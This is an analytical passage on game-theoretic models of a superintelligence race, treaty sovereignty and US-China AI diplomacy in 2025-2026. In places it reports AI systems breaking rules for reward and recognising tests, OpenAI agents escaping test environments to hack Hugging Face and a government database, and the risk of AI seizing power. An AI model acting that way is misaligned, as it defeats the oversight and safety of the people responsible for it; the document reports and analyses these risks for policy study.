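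The United States accepted the two agreements under which outsiders could most easily penalize it for breaking the rules, and rejected three that had no penalties. Opponents attacked the World Trade Organization as a threat to sovereignty. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported it after Clinton agreed to back a panel of American judges to review its rulings. Congress never created the panel. Hovi and Skodvin conclude that material costs and benefits decide the American position when they are large, and that concern for sovereignty is likely to decide it when they are small.

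A country joins a treaty when its expected net gain, *g*, exceeds the penalty *n* from the worked example. A refusal when *g* is only 0.2 shows that *n* is above 0.2, but *n* could be 0.3 or 3. Refusals to join the Law of the Sea and the Disabilities Convention therefore show that the penalty exists, but not that it is large. Montreal and the World Trade Organization show that it was smaller than some substantial gains. The penalty may also differ between treaties, since a list of banned gases leaves less to interpretation than a duty to prepare for pandemics.

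Six decisions by one country are too few to settle the matter, and the voting rules differed between them. The trade agreement needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress. The Disabilities Convention got 61 votes in the Senate and would have passed under the same rule. Kyoto would probably have failed even without sovereignty objections, because it was expensive.

Negotiators often try to satisfy defenders of sovereignty by removing penalties and adding assurances that no outside body can give orders. American opponents still rejected both the Disabilities Convention, which had no penalties, and WHO, which could only advise. If Hoffman and his colleagues are right about enforcement, such concessions may also leave the treaty too weak to achieve much. China and India joined the ozone treaty, which did have penalties, after other countries offered them something worth more than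 the freedom they gave up.

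## Whether self-interest favours a race to superintelligence

Building superintelligence first might give a country power over every other country, a much larger gain than the cheap refrigerant it would get by breaking the ozone treaty, so neo-realists usually expect great powers to race for it. That expectation assumes that the winner would control what it built. If it might not, a state that cares only about its own survival would be in danger whether it lost the race or won it, and refusing to race could be in its self-interest.

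### A lead as insurance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligent systems to do military research so fast that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks the leader could probably find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them.

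He also fears a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but a government with robots programmed to obey could put down any revolt or coup.

Aschenbrenner accepts that people may struggle to control superintelligence, and he treats this as another reason to get ahead. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to work on safety and still be 18 months ahead, whereas a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. He considers a treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety would also see how much it could gain by breaking out of it. He would rather have an alliance of democracies pull ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else.

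Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that accelerating could make relations between the great powers more stable.

### When a selfish state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the logic of racing with a model of two states that care only about themselves. Each state either races or pauses, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 1 − *A*, where *A* is the winner's advantage, so when *A* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

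Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and that a winner that paused always keeps it. They took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction in such surveys is often about 5%, but in one of them between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction.

If two states are evenly matched (*A* = 1) and behave alike, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

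| What a state receives | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, the game is a stag hunt, in which a state should pause if it is at least 48% confident that its rival will. When *C* is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, because it still has some chance of reaching superintelligence first and safely. The boundaries between these cases are at about 1.6 and 8.9.

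The lower boundary comes from comparing the table's first two rows. A state whose rival has paused will also pause if

*C* > *A* × *q* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) / *r* − 1

Here *r* is the chance that a racing winner loses control, *q* is the chance that this state would lose if both behaved alike, and *σ* measures how much luck affects the result. With *A* = 1, *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, *C* has to exceed 2.9 before a moratorium is stable, and if the risk is 30%, *C* has to exceed only 0.6. (Riskier racing is also faster in this model, so the danger alone would matter even more than these figures suggest.)

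The condition is met if leaders consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as supremacy would be good. Most people probably would, but Roussel and colleagues think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present. They take petitions, polls and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that leaders are coming to see the danger as greater, though these are weak evidence of how a president would weigh extinction against defeat.

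The model's "pause" also differs from what most people mean by a moratorium. Both states stop to make their systems safe, and then one of them builds superintelligence and dominates the other. The model optimistically assumes that the pause removes all the danger. A ban under which nobody built superintelligence would leave both states closer to their current position.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

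Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, found a similar dividing line in a simpler model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two equal countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between careful and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets a larger prize than the second, and if either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by a fixed amount to reflect the added danger.

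Suppose the first country to reach superintelligence gets a payoff of 10 and the second gets 2, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then raises its expected payoff by 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, before counting the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that danger reduces each country's expected payoff by less than 2, and in a stag hunt if the reduction is more than 2. The paper's title therefore describes only one of its two results.

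In RAND's model, a country always does best to accelerate once its rival has, however great the danger, because the rival's acceleration already exposes both to the full danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful country can prevent the catastrophe by winning the race, which is why pausing unilaterally can make sense. The case for unilateral restraint therefore depends on whether a careful country could still reach superintelligence first.

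Abraham and colleagues also let the countries develop AI over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose the danger in the example lowers the payoff by 1, so that accelerating alone is still tempting by a margin of 1. For restraint to hold, careful development has to yield only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 1 more if the chance is 50%. Waiting until AGI looks close would thus make an agreement harder to keep. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

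In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons against it. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed state, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which is when engineers would find it hardest to keep control. Even if the project succeeded, it would give a few people the means to overthrow their own country's constitution.

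They conclude that the race is a stag hunt and give example payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than about an 11% chance of its rival also showing restraint. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two payoffs, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did, but the text makes clear that they meant a stag hunt.) The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why imperfect verification could be enough if a mutual race is much worse than mutual restraint.

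Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that two states might need little more than proof of each other's rationality. Even a perfectly rational state races in a stag hunt if it expects its rival to race. They also warn about concentrated power, but while citizens have reason to fear it, the officials or executives who expect to hold it may find it attractive.

Several other papers argue against racing, including *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), but they are not fully independent. Leonard Dung is an author of that paper, the one by Roussel and colleagues, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two of Roussel's other co-authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma under certain payoff conditions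 and that, on most of eight dimensions, it is harder to coordinate than the weapons that states have managed to control.

### What the leader does with a lead

The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, and *C* is 3, the leader does better to pause even if the follower races, with an expected payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.30. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% in a mutual race to under 6%, because the careful leader usually still wins.

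The follower does not pause, however, because it has so little chance of winning by careful work. Racing gives it 0.15 and pausing gives it 0.12. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among people playing a simplified race. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A government that has fallen behind has the same incentive to gamble, although it differs from a volunteer in an experiment.

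Sharing the winnings could remove that incentive. If the loser of a safe race received 30% of the value of victory, the follower in this example would get 0.38 by pausing and 0.34 by racing, so both states would pause. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer benefits in return for limits could therefore work, but it might work better if the offer came before the leader had won.

Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the leading country gaining its lead safely and then using it to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions both assumptions. China might attack the United States before it finished, or overtake it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, and according to the paper, there is little sign that the Trump administration would make safety a priority. The paper also questions whether China is racing to superintelligence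 now. If it isn't, an American sprint could push it into the race. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could easily steal the key methods from American laboratories, which would leave the United States very little time to use its lead.

### Doubts about control and about victory

People can favour racing simply because they don't expect anyone to lose control of superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for how likely loss of control must be for mutual restraint to be stable. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe is *R* times as bad as victory is good, the chance of losing control must exceed 1/(1 + *R*), which is 10% when *R* is 9 and 1% when *R* is 99. A government that put *R* at 9 and the chance at 2% would be right to build, given those estimates.

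Nobody can directly measure the chance that a superintelligent system would seize power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when someone is testing them. Both facts make a seizure of power harder to rule out, though neither shows that it would happen. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define a thing that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of, and the paper's reply is that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

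Fearon also doubts the value of winning, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the loser keeps its deterrent and much of its independence. In the evenly matched case above, cutting the winner's advantage *A* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the *C* needed for a moratorium from 1.6 to 0.8.

Scepticism about superintelligence does not clearly favour racing. Someone who thinks AI will be too weak to escape human control has less reason to fear it, but also less reason to think it could conquer a nuclear power. The case for racing is strongest for people who expect AI to be both overwhelmingly powerful and reliably under human control.

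### Showing restraint

Even in a stag hunt, a state that wants mutual restraint has to know what its rival is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities made slow, careful development harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about detection, because building superintelligence would currently require enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make widely available hardware sufficient. States may therefore be able to police a ban by satellite for some years, but not indefinitely.

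In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a state that goes ahead and builds powerful AI. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use such AI to destroy its rivals' independence, even if it easily could. The purpose is to keep a frightened rival from starting a war to stop the project.

Promises of this kind are hard to believe because a state that gained overwhelming power would no longer need to care much about its reputation or sanctions. Its intentions could also change if a new government took over or if power changed the existing one.

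Spending money to look peaceful does not help much. Suppose a peaceful government would gain 10 from avoiding a war while it finished its project, and an aggressive one would gain 100 because it could then dominate everyone. Both would pay 8 to reassure the rival, so the rival could not tell from the payment which kind of government it faced. A deposit that the state forfeited if it attacked would be more informative. But in this example the deposit would have to exceed the aggressive government's gain from attacking, and Patell and Guest doubt that any realistic sum could.

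Another option is to make domination technically impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave, so that it would refuse to help with conquest. But engineers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Foreign inspectors would also have to confirm that no country had a secret system without the rule, and a system that followed the rule might still help design a successor that didn't. The AI could also help with research that looked harmless but led to weapons that worked without it.

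Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world in which rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone decisive power, a 60% chance that the United States would get that power first if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall chance of China losing its independence this way is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. Measures that halved the 80% figure would cut the total to 12%, which might be enough to prevent a war even though China still did not trust the United States.

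Restraint of this kind would also make a race less attractive. A state that expects to keep its independence even if it loses has less reason to cut corners to win. States would also have less reason to do so if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

### Defeat as a catastrophe

National feeling could make self-interest favour a race by making defeat seem as bad as the end of humanity. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. They count a Chinese victory as equal to a loss of control. Holding back therefore looks twice as dangerous as building, so the United States builds.

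Suppose instead that defeat is only a fraction *f* as bad as a catastrophe, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*f*), compared with 0.1 for building. If we ignore what else the United States might gain by winning, it should hold back when *f* is below about 0.44. The two versions use the same facts about AI and differ only in how bad defeat is considered to be.

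*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman called this attitude "enmity" in a 2016 model. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and sets how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

In the evenly matched case from Roussel and colleagues, a moratorium is impossible under maximum enmity, where a state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe. (They do not consider maximum enmity, since the loser in their model never gets less than 0.) Such a state cares only about its chance of winning safely. Racing raises that chance from 50% to 69% if its rival pauses, and from about 18% to about 43% if its rival races. The state therefore races either way, however terrible a catastrophe would be. A moratorium becomes impossible even before enmity reaches its maximum, once defeat is more than about 39% as bad as a catastrophe.

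Fear of defeat can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma when one state still wins even if both pause. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that joins the agreement cannot lose to a rival that keeps it. Fear of defeat then raises the trust required but leaves the game a stag hunt. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and that catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory is good (*R* = 9). A state that thinks defeat is as bad as victory is good needs to be at least 44% confident that its rival will keep the agreement, and this rises to 80% if it thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe. Fiercely hostile countries might therefore find a complete ban easier to accept than a joint slowdown, if they could verify it.

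National pride can also raise the value of coming first. If it doubles that value, *R* falls from 9 to 4.5, and restraint is stable only if the chance of losing control exceeds 18%, rather than 10%.

People who love their country can still disagree about whether defeat is worse than a global catastrophe. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that nuclear war was better than defeat. But when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American bomb project, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

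Fear of defeat can have sources other than national feeling. Neo-realists assume that the worst outcome for a state is to be at an enemy's mercy, and Aschenbrenner says that he fears lasting tyranny because nobody can be sure of having the right values. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which draws on Sears, argues instead that his essays tell a story of national danger, and that this story makes the race he describes more likely.

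Researchers could separate fear of tyranny from dislike of losing to China by asking people how large a risk of extinction they would accept to prevent permanent rule by a Chinese dictator, and how large a risk to prevent permanent rule by an American one. Either dictator would end self-government for good, so people who feared only tyranny should give similar answers to both questions. A much higher figure for the Chinese dictator would suggest that people also minded losing to China.

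## The United States and China on coordinating AI, 2025–2026

The American and Chinese governments both say they are defending sovereignty. Donald Trump's government has opposed international rules for AI at the UN since 2025, but in the autumn of 2026 it made small arrangements on AI with China, the country it most wants to beat. Xi Jinping's government calls for global rules but has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

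### Refusals in New York and a new organisation in Shanghai

On 23 September 2025 Trump asked other leaders at the UN General Assembly to stop developing biological and nuclear weapons, and said that a verification system using AI could offer some protection, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). But the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

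The Lexington Institute's sympathetic commentary *Kratsios On AI* took two messages from the speech: that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, and that the United States would lead the world in AI permanently. Only the first is about self-rule, because permanent leadership is a claim to national rank.

American policy had been different a year earlier. In March 2024 Joe Biden's government led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which China co-sponsored, and that July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI. Neither resolution was binding. Under Trump, the United States objected even to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power over anyone. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. The panel's first report, in July, made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought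 these would politicise its evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The panel presented that report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. According to the report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

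China opened a second forum ten days later. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. Its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and several African countries, but no Western ones. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

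The organisation promises cooperation more than restraint. The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It does not mention inspections or limits on what members may build. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a July forum thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments.

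Washington launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. That June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. On 2 September, ministers from the G20 group of major economies, which includes China, agreed on a text about innovation, standards and intellectual property, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). So Trump's government signs international statements on AI when they promote the technology.

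### Five days in September

Trump returned to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Speakers brought up AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the debate, up from five in 2022.

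The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how, in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

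The heads of two American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a way for states to verify the capabilities of advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that humans should keep the final say over its military use, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

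The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not have bound either against its will. Kratsios's stated objection was that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This resembles Rabkin's fear that limited international bodies do not stay limited.

As Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September ended, the two governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

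IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake" and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. In these documents the term covers all AI, not only systems far more capable than people. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it, but China's text included no such statement. Each government could use its preferred term with its own public without harming the other, which is rarely possible in disputes about inspectors.

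Berkowitz points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

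Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Trump denounced the "globalist scheme", so Trump did not change his mind between the speech and the agreement.

### Shenzhen and Geneva

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

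Bessent's description of the understanding on military AI varied within one interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second, narrower wording might permit a drone to choose and attack a single vehicle. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), from Voice of America, reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

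The United States kept restricting China's access to computing power throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Two days after Shenzhen, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. They had discussed such weapons for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted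 binding rules.

The Geneva conference works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China could each have blocked the decision, and each can still block the final text. Definitions may matter as much as this power to block. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them as lethal systems that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what their makers expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, a term that is also open to wide interpretation.

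A rule about human involvement is also hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and engineers could change one into the other with a software update.

### Two uses of the word "sovereignty"

American officials use sovereignty as an argument against outside authority. In his 2025 speech, Kratsios contrasted bureaucratic management with the "independence and sovereignty of nations". Officials also use sovereignty to sell American AI. Brookings notes that the White House promotes "the export of full-stack American AI technology packages", which combine chips, models and software. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told other governments that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, and that they should not wait until they could build everything themselves.

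A country that buys such a package may get better hospitals or tax offices, but it gains little independence because the seller can still cut off updates, chips or access to models. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government barred people living outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company suspended access worldwide. European lawmakers renewed calls for digital independence. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

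Chinese officials use "sovereignty" mainly to mean that states are equal and may choose freely. In a July 2026 position paper for the UN, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and that no country should have to take sides. It also opposed technological monopolies and "hegemony". This argument suits China, which is under American export controls, and Chinese companies that want foreign customers. It also appeals to smaller states, because many of them want both American and Chinese suppliers.

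The choice belongs to governments, however. China's government decides which chatbots its own public may use, and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that Beijing champions state control in the name of sovereignty. A UN based on sovereign equality would also favor China, which has more support than the United States among developing countries on this subject. Even so, China would have to accept some restraint if other states took its principles seriously. Under the principle that no country should be forced to take sides, China could not punish others for buying American AI.

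Susan Aaronson, an American scholar of trade and technology, offers a way to judge policies that governments defend as sovereignty. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), she distinguishes efforts to develop AI at home from "AI nationalism", policies that make it harder for other countries to develop it. Keeping chips, data or models from other countries can count as AI nationalism, but paying for university computers does not. She warns that AI nationalist policies may alienate allies and lead other governments to adopt similar ones.

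The June restriction on Anthropic's models and the controls on chips both count as AI nationalism under this test. Chinese limits on exports of the rare earths that electronics factories need would also count, but WAICO's training programmes would not. Subsidies are harder to classify, since a rich government that buys a large share of the world's chips leaves fewer for everyone else, even if it means no harm. Aaronson accepts that officials may hamper other countries without intending to.

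Her term describes how a policy affects others, not why a government adopts it. A neo-realist would restrict chips to keep a rival's army weak, and a government that felt no pride in its technology might do the same.

### What each would allow outsiders to check

Neither government has had to answer a serious request for inspection, but their domestic rules give some idea of what they might accept.

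| Kind of check | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the rival about an incident | Agreed, with details undefined | Agreed, with details undefined |
| Showing a model to its own government before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days early | Required for many public chatbots |
| A shared international test | Opposes new global governance structures | Has proposed one for cybersecurity risks |
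| The rival's inspectors in laboratories or data centres | No public offer | No public offer |

The American entry on early access comes from an executive order of June 2026, which expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so an American company may decline to show its newest model to the US government. Washington would find it awkward to promise Chinese inspectors more access than it requires for American officials, and Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

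China's government could order its companies to admit inspectors. But it could also use that power to hide a project, so Americans might want more intrusive checks. China's proposed standard for rating the cybersecurity risks of large models is useful, but it does not require anyone to visit a data centre, so a state could submit one model for testing and keep a stronger one to itself.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so foreigners with enough computing power can already run and examine those models without permission. Such testing exposes no military secrets, but it happens after training, when a dangerous system would already exist. Tanner and colleagues also note that Chinese companies have begun to release models in stages under commercial pressure.

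Both countries have admitted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, so neither rejects all foreign inspection. But chemical plants are less central to their rivalry than AI laboratories, which also hold far more secrets that an inspector could take away.

### Who says there is a race

American officials often justify their refusals by pointing to a race with China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the claim that the two countries are racing to build AI so powerful that the winner will dominate the other. He found that this claim came mainly from people and organisations associated with the United States. It is separate from the competition to sell chips and chatbots, which is plainly real.

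Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, supports him by describing a meeting in Tokyo where an AI expert from a leading Chinese university gave a very different account from that of American technology executives. Tanner and colleagues describe Chinese state policy on AI as following the pattern of earlier information technologies and emphasizing the spread of AI through the economy. The American government's 2025 plan for AI, by contrast, has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters.

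There is also evidence on the other side. Tanner and colleagues found that forum speakers distinguished Chinese policy from Chinese industry, whose talk of superintelligence resembles that of American firms. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as its long-term goal. Chinese state media and commentators also seem willing to describe AI as a race when China is doing well. According to Asia Times (2026), they have said that Washington sought AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the race.

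What governments say may also differ from what they do. A country with 15% of the computing power of the largest machines has good reason to stress practical uses, whatever it would attempt with 75%. Chinese officials might also avoid boasting about superintelligence because it would give Washington a reason to tighten its controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is good evidence of who spread the story, but weaker evidence of China's intentions. Better evidence would be the share of their computing power that Chinese companies devote to training their most advanced models, and whether that share rises when they can buy more chips.

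If it is mainly Americans who describe AI as a race, the structure of world politics cannot fully explain why, because China also faces a world with no authority above states. Neo-realists can reply that the leading country and the one behind it have different reasons to talk about a race. But the idea matters even if it began as an exaggeration, since each country's spending gives the other some reason to believe it.

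### The companies' interest

A government might refuse rules simply because its companies make money without them. In September, Trump gave growth as his reason. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, and foreign standards could raise their costs or help cheaper Chinese rivals. China's defence of free choice is also commercially useful. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that preparations for the incident channel took place alongside trade talks, and Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the summit's agenda.

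Commercial interest explains American statements better than it explains American actions. The June restriction cut Anthropic off from paying customers, and chip controls cost Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sales in China. Trump relaxed those controls by allowing licensed sales of the H200, a chip below Nvidia's best, but Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it. The government also closed the rental market, which it probably would not have done if profit had been its main concern.

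The executives' appeal to the Security Council also fits this explanation poorly, since Altman and Amodei asked for rules that their own government opposed. They might expect common standards to burden smaller competitors more than themselves, but they also asked for outside verification, which would hurt any company with secrets to keep. Interests also differ within the industry, since a chipmaker gains from a race between laboratories, while the laboratories may want to slow it down.

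### Which explanation fits

All four positions can explain an incident channel, because it gives both sides similar benefits, requires no inspectors and creates no authority above either side. The channel is therefore weak evidence for any one position over the others. To use invented figures, if such a channel was 90% likely under one position and 80% likely under another, someone who began with no preference between the two should now favour the first by only 53 to 47. The other decisions are more informative, especially those on which Trump and Biden differed.

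| | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding UN resolutions and panels on AI | Led one resolution and supported another | Opposed |
| Narrow understandings with China | Talks on AI, and human control of nuclear decisions | Dialogue, incident channel, and a human role in military decisions |
| China's access to chips | Tightened controls | Allowed one more chip, then restricted rented computing power |

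Washington turned against the UN because of a change of government and the new government's view of sovereignty. International anarchy, the American lead and the difficulty of verification were much the same under both governments, so they do not explain the shift. As with the Disabilities Convention, though, the United States lost little by refusing, because the UN bodies would not have limited American AI. The policies with larger consequences for security changed less.

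Trump objected to authority above the state. National pride directed against China explains the record poorly, because it should have made a deal with Xi harder for him to accept than a meeting organised by France, and he found the deal easier. Defenders of sovereignty such as Rabkin would have expected roughly this result, since a dialogue and a telephone line leave every later decision with the governments. Like Nixon, Trump is also somewhat protected from the charge of being soft on an enemy. This may have made the summit easier, although Biden, who had less of this protection, reached similar understandings.

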